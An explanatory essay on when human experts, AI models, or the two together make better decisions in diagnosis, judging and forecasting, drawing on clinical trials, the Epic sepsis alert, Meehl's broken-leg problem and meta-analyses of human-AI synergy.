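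The trial used only six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors ran from 2 to 30 percentage points. That is weak evidence for the conclusion many commentators drew, that the doctors made the machine's results worse. The model is now several generations old, so the trial is mostly of historical interest, but it did make people doubt that adding a doctor to a good model necessarily improves the result.

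Management, which means deciding what to do for the patient, is harder to grade than diagnosis because there are often several reasonable plans, while a diagnosis usually has a right answer. In a trial the same group published in 2025, 92 doctors made management decisions for five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. A panel of experts wrote the scoring guide, so the scores measure how closely each answer matched the panel's view of good care. The trial involved no real patients, so it could not measure the effect on their health.

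### Tests with real patients

Real records are messier than written cases. Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, with two experienced doctors on the records of nearly 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors diagnosed each patient at three points in the visit, starting with the first assessment on arrival, when the least information was available. At that point the model gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for the doctors. The gap narrowed as more information was added to the records. The doctors who graded the answers did not know which were the model's.

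This is better evidence than the written cases, because nobody had removed the irrelevant facts to make a good puzzle. But it compares a model with doctors who were also only reading. The doctor on duty could look at the patient, ask another question and notice that the pain got worse when the patient moved.

The Penda Health study, published in 2025, tested an AI tool during real consultations. Penda runs primary care clinics in Nairobi and worked with OpenAI on the tool, AI Consult, which checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

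The study shows that a model can spot real errors in an ordinary clinic, which tests on written cases cannot show. It doesn't show whether the model judges cases better than a clinician, because it never tested the model alone. Part of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care, since a clinician who gets a yellow signal for a missing detail may write it down, and reviewers who see only the record will then find fewer faults.

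The patients' own reports were less conclusive. At follow-up, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial would need follow-up reports from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a large reduction in errors may hardly change how many feel better a week later.

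### Judges and precedent

Questions of law have no later outcome, such as a biopsy result or a missed court date, to show who was right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal in an international war crimes trial. The experiment used four versions of it, varying whether the materials presented the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

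Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved more like the model, so strict attention to precedent does not seem to be unique to machines. People may learn it in law school and lose the habit after they become judges.

Whether the judges or the model did better depends on what counts as a good judicial decision, which more data would not settle. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. If a defendant's character has no legal bearing on the appeal, the judges made a mistake. But someone who thinks judges should soften the law when it would produce an unjust result could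 say the mistake was GPT-4o's.

*Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up by Posner and Saran, used a more ordinary dispute, over which state's law applied to a car accident. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so about half the time. This looks more like error by the judges, although some versions of the case used a flexible legal standard, under which the correct result is open to argument. The judges also had less than an hour and no real parties before them.

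GPT-5's perfect consistency also needs careful interpretation. Unlike a hundred judges, a hundred runs of one model share the same training and will tend to share the same mistakes. Posner himself argued in a lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that language models are unlikely to replace human judges in the near future, despite their growing sophistication.

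### Did the experts have the same information?

Testing experts and AI on the same information can put the experts at a disadvantage, even though it seems fair. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did better on average when they had contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. A test that removes this information measures how well a radiologist reads an image, which is only part of the job.

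Taking away an expert's usual resources can matter even more. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests one step at a time, as a doctor would. It got 80% of the cases right, while 21 doctors averaged 20% on a subset. The doctors could not search the internet, open a textbook or ask a colleague, and most were generalists who would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The journal had also picked the cases because they were puzzling, so the results are weak evidence about routine clinical work.

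But comparisons that give people and machines equal information can also make people look better than they would in practice. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, draws on more than 130 variables and still predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, though, that the workers in that experiment learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which a judge seldom does. In experiments without such feedback, people were considerably less accurate. The workers also saw only a short list of relevant facts, while a real judge has to pick these out from police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner in court.

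That may be why the New York judges did worse than an algorithm that had less information. Extra information only helps people who can tell which parts of it matter. Some judges can, and a later section discusses those who improve on an algorithm by overriding it.

### Did the researchers measure the real goal?

Most of these comparisons use a substitute for the outcome the institution wants. A court wants to prevent crime, but researchers can only count recorded arrests or convictions, which also depend on where the police patrol. An algorithm that predicts arrests very well may partly be predicting police activity. Missed court dates are a better measure because the court itself records them, but they are not what most people fear when a judge releases someone.

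In medicine, a correct diagnosis is worth most when it changes the treatment. If a patient with chest pain needs a scan whichever of two illnesses is more likely, naming the right one on arrival does little for the patient. Substitute measures such as diagnostic accuracy are still useful when measuring patients' outcomes would take years or require tens of thousands of patients. The Penda researchers' error ratings detected a change that the patients' reports could not confirm.

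### Who turned the case into text?

Someone has to describe a case before a language model can judge it. In the Boston study, a nurse had already spoken to the patient, taken measurements and decided what to write down. The written cases gave the model even more help, because the people who wrote them knew the diagnosis and included the facts needed to reach it. Good results on such texts show that a model can reason from good notes that someone else has prepared.

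Andrew Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the British public in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to language models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the same problems with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important details, and sometimes the model suggested the right condition but they did not use it in their answer.

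Doctors would describe a case much better than these participants did, so the gap should be smaller in a hospital. Developers can also train a model to ask the questions itself. In 2026 researchers from Google and a Boston hospital reported on 100 real patients who chatted with such a system, AMIE, before a primary care appointment. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans similar in overall quality to those of the patients' doctors. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective, perhaps because the doctors had met the patients and knew what the clinic could offer. A safety supervisor watched the chats, and every patient still saw a doctor.

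## Who copes better with unfamiliar cases?

Most tests of experts against machines measure average accuracy, and most cases in any large set resemble earlier ones. People who want a human to make the final decision are often thinking of the exceptions. They claim that a model can only extend patterns from past cases, while a person can reason about an unprecedented situation.

The claim that people cope better with unfamiliar cases can mean that their accuracy falls less than a model's, or that they are more accurate than the model on those cases. Suppose a model is right in 95% of familiar cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and an expert is right in 85% and 78%. The model's accuracy falls by 15 points and the expert's by seven, but the model is still slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar cases. Accuracy is a reason to give those cases to people only if people are more accurate on them,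 and evidence that models get worse doesn't establish that.

### A sepsis alarm in April 2020

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is now used on. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) trace it in hospitals to changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. A new scanner can cause it, as can a celebrity's diagnosis that prompts people with few symptoms to get tested.

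Their main example is software from the health records company Epic Systems that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients with fever had COVID-19 instead.

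Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The software flagged 9% of patients each day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Part of the rise may have been justified, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Finlayson's group calls the alerts spurious, and one of its members chaired the committee that switched the software off. The counts alone can't confirm that the alerts were spurious, because Wong and colleagues did not check how many were right.

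Moving a model to a new place can also change the kinds of cases it handles. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same software performs better in some hospitals than in others.

A model may stay confident when it is wrong, as in this invented example. Suppose that in 2019, 30 of every 100 patients with a certain fever and pulse had sepsis, so a well-calibrated model gave them all a 30% risk. In April 2020, the usual 100 patients arrive along with 200 more who have the same fever and pulse but have COVID-19 without sepsis. The true risk is now 10%, but the model still gives 30% because its inputs look the same as before.

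An input far outside the usual range can even make a model more confident. For example, a simple model might calculate risk as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is twice the number of degrees by which a patient's temperature exceeds 39°C. At 40°C the risk is 88%. If a faulty thermometer reads 60°C, the risk is almost exactly 100%, although no living patient could be that hot. The formula doesn't measure how unusual the input is. Engineers can add a separate check for that, and an institution can pass the cases it flags to a person.

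The nurses in Michigan noticed that something had changed, which is a good reason to keep people working closely with the software. Knowing how to respond to a new situation is harder. In the same months, many doctors gave COVID-19 patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, while the World Health Organization advised against the routine use of steroids. RECOVERY, a large British trial, then found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths and that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut them by about a third among patients on ventilators. Doctors had reasoned from similar diseases, as people do when there is no precedent, and they needed data from thousands of patients to learn that they were wrong.

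### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl, who compared experts with formulas in the 1950s, accepted that an expert should sometimes ignore the formula. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema this week, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg, the observer should predict he will stay at home. A broken leg is easy to confirm and its effect is obvious, but it is too rare for the formula to include.

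Meehl warned that experts see too many "broken legs", meaning cases special enough to make a formula wrong. Suppose a formula for a yes-or-no outcome is normally right 80% of the time, and an expert overrides it in 120 cases. In 20 of them the broken leg is real and the formula is wrong. In the other 100 the expert is mistaken about the case being special, so the formula is right in 80 and wrong in 20. The overrides therefore correct 40 mistakes and create 80. Overriding reduces mistakes only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, which here means that more than three in eight of the supposed broken legs must be real.

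Some psychologists thought every case was special. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a young offender does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of offenders from similar homes do. He will either reoffend or not, depending on the pattern of his own life. Meehl agreed that each case is unique, but he didn't think this made frequencies useless. He and his colleagues later gave the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The event is unique and the player will either live or die, yet everyone would choose the gun with one bullet.

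Language models can handle some broken-leg cases, in which one unusual fact should override the usual prediction, but only if someone has written that fact in the file. When nobody has, a doctor who sees the patient wince has an advantage. That advantage comes from being in the room, so it is little evidence of who reasons better.

### What do people mean by judgement?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished between deciding and choosing in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is calculation, which people can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which for Weizenbaum also involves emotion and the experience of living a human life. He was partly answering John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had claimed that judges know nothing we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought computers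 should not do certain tasks even if they could. His distinction does not depend on whether a case is familiar, since a judge still chooses when she sentences her thousandth burglar.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement bears more directly on unfamiliar cases. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls what computers do "reckoning", meaning calculation with representations of the world. Judgement, in his sense, is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world itself and takes responsibility for acting well in it. Someone with judgement knows that a record is different from the thing it describes, and cares when the two don't match. A reckoning system puts a thermometer reading of 60 into a formula, while a nurse compares it with the patient, who is sitting up and talking, and rejects it.

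Smith's account predicts that reckoning will fail when the records stop matching the world, as in Michigan. But a language model might also reject a patient's temperature of 60°C. Smith could reply that the model still doesn't care about the patient, and no accuracy test could refute that. Researchers can therefore test his prediction about mistakes but not his view of what judgement is.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgement" to mean working out payoffs. In their model, it takes effort to think through each possible situation, and an institution can do this in advance for common situations but not for thousands of rare ones. A case may therefore be unfamiliar because nobody has yet worked out what is at stake, even if a machine recognises it perfectly well.

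People who say that a case "needs judgement" may mean that its facts are new or that the values involved are in dispute. A case can have either problem without the other.

| | People broadly agree on the goal | People disagree about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | Finding a broken wrist on an X-ray | Deciding how much delay honest claimants should bear to prevent fraud |
| Unfamiliar facts | Treating the first COVID-19 patients | Sharing too few ventilators among them |

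More evidence can solve the problems in the left-hand column. Almost everyone wanted the COVID-19 patients to survive, and a trial showed which drug helped. But no trial could show whether the last ventilator should go to the youngest patient or the first to arrive, and neither people nor machines can settle such questions by being more accurate about unfamiliar facts.

### When is an expert's intuition reliable?

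The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, often with great success. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, but feedback from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

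Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. This works only if the same cues tend to precede the same outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition, but nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both, and some could spot a dangerous infection before a blood test showed it.

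These conditions are a problem for the usual argument, because an expert has had no chance to learn the cues in a truly unfamiliar case. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage. The firefighters have learned a great deal from years of house fires, but perhaps not how to judge how long that building will stand. They may still feel as sure as usual, since confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. The thermometer formula has a similar defect.

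Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor with a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself.

Klein emphasises, however, that good experts recognise when a case fits no known pattern, and then stop and search for an explanation. This search is slow, deliberate reasoning, so the limits on intuition don't apply to it in the same way. It may involve ordering another test, ringing a colleague or going to look at the building. But a reviewer who has 20 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation can do none of this, and has to fall back on intuition in the cases where it is least reliable.

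### Medical questions that break the pattern

If models only match patterns, a small change that breaks the pattern should cause errors. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct answer in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should choose the new option because the diagnosis is no longer listed, whereas a model that links familiar symptoms to a familiar answer will probably choose a wrong one.

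All six models did worse on the 68 altered questions, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.3, from Meta, fell from about 80% correct to 42%, while DeepSeek-R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, lost about nine percentage points. All the models are now old. Offering "None of the other answers" as an option also tends to make questions harder for people, so without doctors' results on the altered questions, the experiment can't show that people cope better.

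*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It scored ten models on their diagnoses of hospital cases and on the reasoning they gave. Across 3,033 answers, the two scores were closely linked and never differed by three points or more, which the paper says rules out superficial pattern-matching. That conclusion is too strong, because a model could recognise a familiar illness from its pattern, then generate a textbook justification and score highly on both. Altering the cases, as Bedi and colleagues did, is a better way to test whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

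Applying knowledge to a realistic case is much harder for models than recalling it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten models scored near the maximum on knowledge of medical guidelines. In real-world scenarios, they averaged 0.77 out of 1 for identifying the relevant clinical information but only 0.16 for the final recommendation, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 0.246. The scoring may be very strict, and comparing models with doctors would require doctors to take the same test. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high exam score as evidence of how well a model handles difficult cases.

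### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of how AI systems deal with something new. The ARC Prize Foundation puts a system into abstract games without explaining the rules or the goal. The system has to experiment to learn what its actions do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

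The higher figure is easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people compared it with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much harness settings affected the older model's score. The fair comparison is between 0.5% and 62.7%, which is still an enormous change in six months. Harnesses matter in practice too, because a hospital that connects a good model to its records badly may get much worse results than the model is capable of.

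ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, using the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. It wrote compact notes on how each game worked and planned from them.

This result is strong evidence that AI systems can work out some unfamiliar situations, but high-stakes work is very different from a game. A player who makes a wrong move loses only that move and learns something about the rules. A doctor can't try five drugs on a patient to see what each one does, and a child protection officer may never learn whether leaving a child at home was right. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

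### Forecasting against skilled people

Forecasting contests come closer to real decisions in one way, because nobody knows the answers yet and so a model can't have memorised them. Organisers often grade forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

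In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model (lower scores are better). That summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants. The best human forecasters were therefore still ahead in 2025, though newer models may have caught up since.

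Many questions in forecasting contests are new only in their details. A forecaster asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, for example, can start from how often it has done so before. The contests reward people and systems that combine past frequencies with recent news and give sensible probabilities, which also matters in bail decisions and medicine. The results are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting kinds of events that have never occurred, and they don't measure how well anyone decides what to do with a forecast.

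Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the mistakes people and language models make on forecasting and social science questions. The errors were positively correlated. When people's predictions were too high, the models' tended to be too high as well. If people handled unfamiliar questions well and models handled only familiar ones, their errors should have had little in common. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. The same events seem to surprise both people and models, perhaps partly because models learn from what people write and some events are hard for anyone to predict.

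### Measuring the rate of unfamiliar cases

The contrast between pattern-finding machines and reasoning people is only partly accurate. It still fits a fixed model like the sepsis alarm fairly well, because such a model cannot check whether its inputs are correct. But it describes the best current systems poorly, and human experts also rely heavily on patterns. People keep an advantage when they can collect facts that nobody has recorded, or when they have time to notice that something is odd and investigate. How much this matters depends on how often such cases occur, which an institution can find out for itself.

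To estimate how many of its cases are unfamiliar, a benefits office could draw 500 recent files at random. Two experienced officials would read every file independently, without seeing the software's output or the outcome. They would mark a file as unfamiliar if it contains a decisive fact that the software doesn't take into account, or if they can't name a comparable earlier case. They would mark disputes about values separately so that these don't inflate the count. If the two officials mark mostly different files, their idea of "unfamiliar" is too vague to use.

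The files need to be a random sample because staff asked to report strange cases will report only those they noticed. If ten of the 500 files are unfamiliar cases, the rate is 2%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 3.7%. That is enough to show whether unfamiliar cases are a routine part of the work, but ten cases are too few to show who handles them better. The office would have to read about 5,000 files to find 100. Officials and the software could then judge those 100 independently, and the office could compare their results wherever the right answer later becomes known.

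Reviewing overrides is an easier check. Each time an official rejects the software's recommendation, she can write down the fact that made the case special, and the office can later count how often the software would have been wrong. If it would have been wrong in less than half of the overridden yes-or-no decisions, the officials are making too many exceptions.

A weekly chart of how often the software issues an alert might give early warning when many cases change at once, which none of the above does. In the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients with sepsis alerts stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. It rose to 11% one week after that case and 15% two weeks after, at least a week before Michigan switched off its alerts.

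## When does a person with a machine beat either alone?

Suppose doctors get 80% of cases right, a program gets 90% right, and doctors who use the program get 86% right. The program has made the doctors more accurate, which is called augmentation. But synergy requires doctors with the program to beat both the doctors alone and the program alone, and here the program alone is more accurate. The doctors would have made fewer wrong diagnoses if they had accepted every answer the program gave.

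Which comparison matters depends on whether the hospital could let the program decide alone. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital mainly needs to know whether the program helps the doctors. If the program could decide alone, the hospital needs either synergy, meaning that doctors and the program together do better than either alone, or some reason other than average accuracy to keep the doctors involved. Many studies, including the Penda Health study in Nairobi, can't show synergy because they don't include a test of the program alone.

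### Pooling 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. They first divided the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If caseworkers average 70 points on a test without software and 76.4 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, the result is 0.64. Hedges' formula then reduces this figure, by about 4% in an experiment with 20 participants, because small samples tend to exaggerate standardised differences.

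If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen person with the software outscores a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. But g doesn't measure how many mistakes an institution would avoid. The same 6.4 points would give a g of 1.28 if the caseworkers' scores were half as spread out.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all results | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
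| Synergy, all results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, people better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, machine better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with a machine than without one, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows differ most. Adding a machine improved the results when people were better at the task, but adding people made the results worse when the machine was better.

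The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results, and its interval includes zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the announcement from the researchers' own business school, nevertheless describes collaborations on these tasks as "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently". That may be true of many individual experiments, but the pooled result is also compatible with a small loss.

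The overall average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or court, because about 98% of the variation between the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The augmentation figure may be too high, because small experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when journals favor positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy.

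In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the pooled result is mostly evidence about that arrangement, which is the one institutions usually choose. Only three of the experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. Their four results showed an average synergy of +0.22, but with so few results the confidence interval was wide, from −0.42 to +0.87.

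### Birds and hotel reviews

One set of experiments in the collection shows how the same design can succeed or fail. Participants saw a case and a machine's answer, sometimes with a description of the machine's accuracy on that type of case. The researchers used the same interface and kind of participants for different tasks, and the machine was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
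|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If participants had chosen between the two answers by tossing a coin, they would have scored 77% on the birds and 64% on the reviews. They did better than that on both tasks, so they had some idea of which answer to trust. If errors were independent, at least one of the two answers would have been right about 95% of the time on the birds and about 88% on the reviews. Participants came close to that limit on the birds but fell well short of it on the reviews.

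Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when their own answer is wrong. Someone who knows birds can look again at the beak when the machine disagrees, while someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little to go on when deciding whether the machine has made a mistake. This hypothesis fits the pooled results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

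### What newer experiments add

Most of the 106 experiments used systems that sort cases into categories, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that they predate the strongest language models. The results had also begun to shift. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Augmentation was +0.53, slightly lower than before. Synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 after they removed eight outlying experiments. The loss has therefore persisted with better machines, at least in experiments that have passed peer review and so tend to use models a year or more old.

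The synergy figure depends on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. It may not apply to the other 91%. Synergy was higher where people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). However, the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent from another developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about inclusion. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. These results are reassuring, but the checks were small, and the researchers ask for larger independent ones.

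### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Pooled averages show how often synergy happens but not how. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives exact conditions for synergy in yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that a person answers first, sees the machine's answer and then gives a final one.

Start with a simple rule, that the final answer never departs from one the person and machine share. Only disagreements can then make a difference. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so there are four possible outcomes:

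- The person rightly holds out against the machine.
- The person wrongly holds out against the machine.
- The person rightly switches to the machine's answer.
- The person wrongly switches to the machine's answer.

As with Meehl's broken legs, the pair beats the machine alone only if people hold out against its answer rightly more often than wrongly. Cases where they switch to its answer don't affect this comparison, because the pair's answer is then the same as the machine's. The pair beats the person alone only if people switch rightly more often than wrongly. Synergy, where the pair beats both the person and the machine, requires both conditions.

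Real doctors sometimes abandon an answer they share with the machine, perhaps because they take another look. The full condition allows for this by adding the right answers they gain that way and subtracting the ones they lose. The table gives counts from two of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In one, radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, and in the other, specialists judged video clips of growths in the bowel.

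| What happened | Knee MRI | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly held out against the machine | 202 | 954 |
| Wrongly held out against the machine | 238 | 251 |
| Rightly switched to the machine's answer | 46 | 827 |
| Wrongly switched to the machine's answer | 21 | 540 |
| Abandoned a shared answer that was wrong | 1 | 245 |
| Abandoned a shared answer that was right | 11 | 173 |
| Accuracy of person alone | 76% | 77% |
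| Accuracy of machine alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 77% | 80% |

In the MRI study, when radiologists kept their own answers despite the machine's disagreement, they lost 36 more right answers than they gained. They lost another ten by abandoning answers they had shared with the machine. They therefore finished with 46 fewer correct answers than the machine. They still did slightly better than they had alone, so there was augmentation but not synergy.

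In the bowel study, when specialists disagreed with the machine, keeping their own answer produced a net gain of 703 right answers, and switching to the machine's produced a net gain of 287. The specialists also abandoned an answer they shared with the machine 418 times, so the simple rule didn't hold, but these changes added a net 72 right answers. Final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for the specialists alone and 73% for the machine alone.

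The radiologists' problem was that when they disagreed with the machine, they kept their own answer almost regardless of who was right. They kept it 91% of the time when they were right and 84% of the time when the machine was right. The bowel specialists were much better at telling the two situations apart, keeping 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts show that in all four studies, doctors who disagreed with a correct machine kept their wrong answer in 59% to 84% of cases. The doctors overrode the machine too readily, possibly because they had already committed themselves to an answer. A later section covers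 the opposite failure, in which people accept the machine's mistakes.

These counts are more useful as illustrations than as measurements, because in five of the seven studies, including the MRI one, researchers simulated the AI instead of running real software. Whoever prepares the simulated advice also determines which cases the AI gets wrong, and synergy depends heavily on which cases those are.

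Some of the totals don't match the descriptions of the studies either. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans would give 1,440 judgements, but the MRI counts add up to 1,548. Seven doctors reading 12 spinal X-rays would give 84 judgements, but that study has 288. Some doctors may have judged the same cases more than once. The arithmetic of the conditions is sound whatever the explanation, but the percentages may not describe the studies accurately.

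### Why different mistakes matter more than high accuracy

A machine that makes more mistakes can be the better partner if its mistakes fall on different cases from the person's. For example, a person who makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases might choose between two machines. Machine A makes 100 mistakes, all on cases the person also gets wrong. Whenever the two disagree, A is right, so the person can never improve on its 900 correct answers. Machine B makes 200 mistakes, all on cases the person gets right, so one of the two is always right. They disagree on 400 cases, and if the person settles 80% of those correctly, the pair gets 920 right.

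Researchers describe the overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if the two parties' mistakes are independent and 1 if both always fail on the same cases. The table assumes that a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If each has an error rate of e and the correlation is r, the share of cases both get wrong is e² + r × e × (1 − e).

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy if every disagreement ends correctly |
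|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 19% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 6% | 83% |

At a correlation of 0.8, even a person who always knew who was right could add only three percentage points. Real people would add less, and might easily make the result worse.

In 2025, Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg proved a "no free lunch" theorem. As Campagner and colleagues summarise it, a rule for combining two parties' answers can't generally guarantee a better result than either alone if it uses only their overall accuracy. Knowing that the doctor is right 80% of the time and the machine 90% isn't enough without some knowledge of the case in hand.

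Kate Donahue and co-workers reached a related result in 2022 by dividing cases into types. They assumed that the pair's error rate on each type falls between the person's and the machine's, as Ferrario explains in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Under that assumption, synergy is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if neither party's error rate varies between types. Synergy therefore requires the person to be better than the machine on some type of case that the institution can identify.

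In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) consider pairs that settle disagreements by confidence, for example by following whichever party is surer. They argue that above a certain correlation of errors, no such rule lets the pair outperform both of its members. As errors overlap more, disagreements get rarer, and in those that remain both parties tend to be unsure, so their confidence no longer shows which one to follow.

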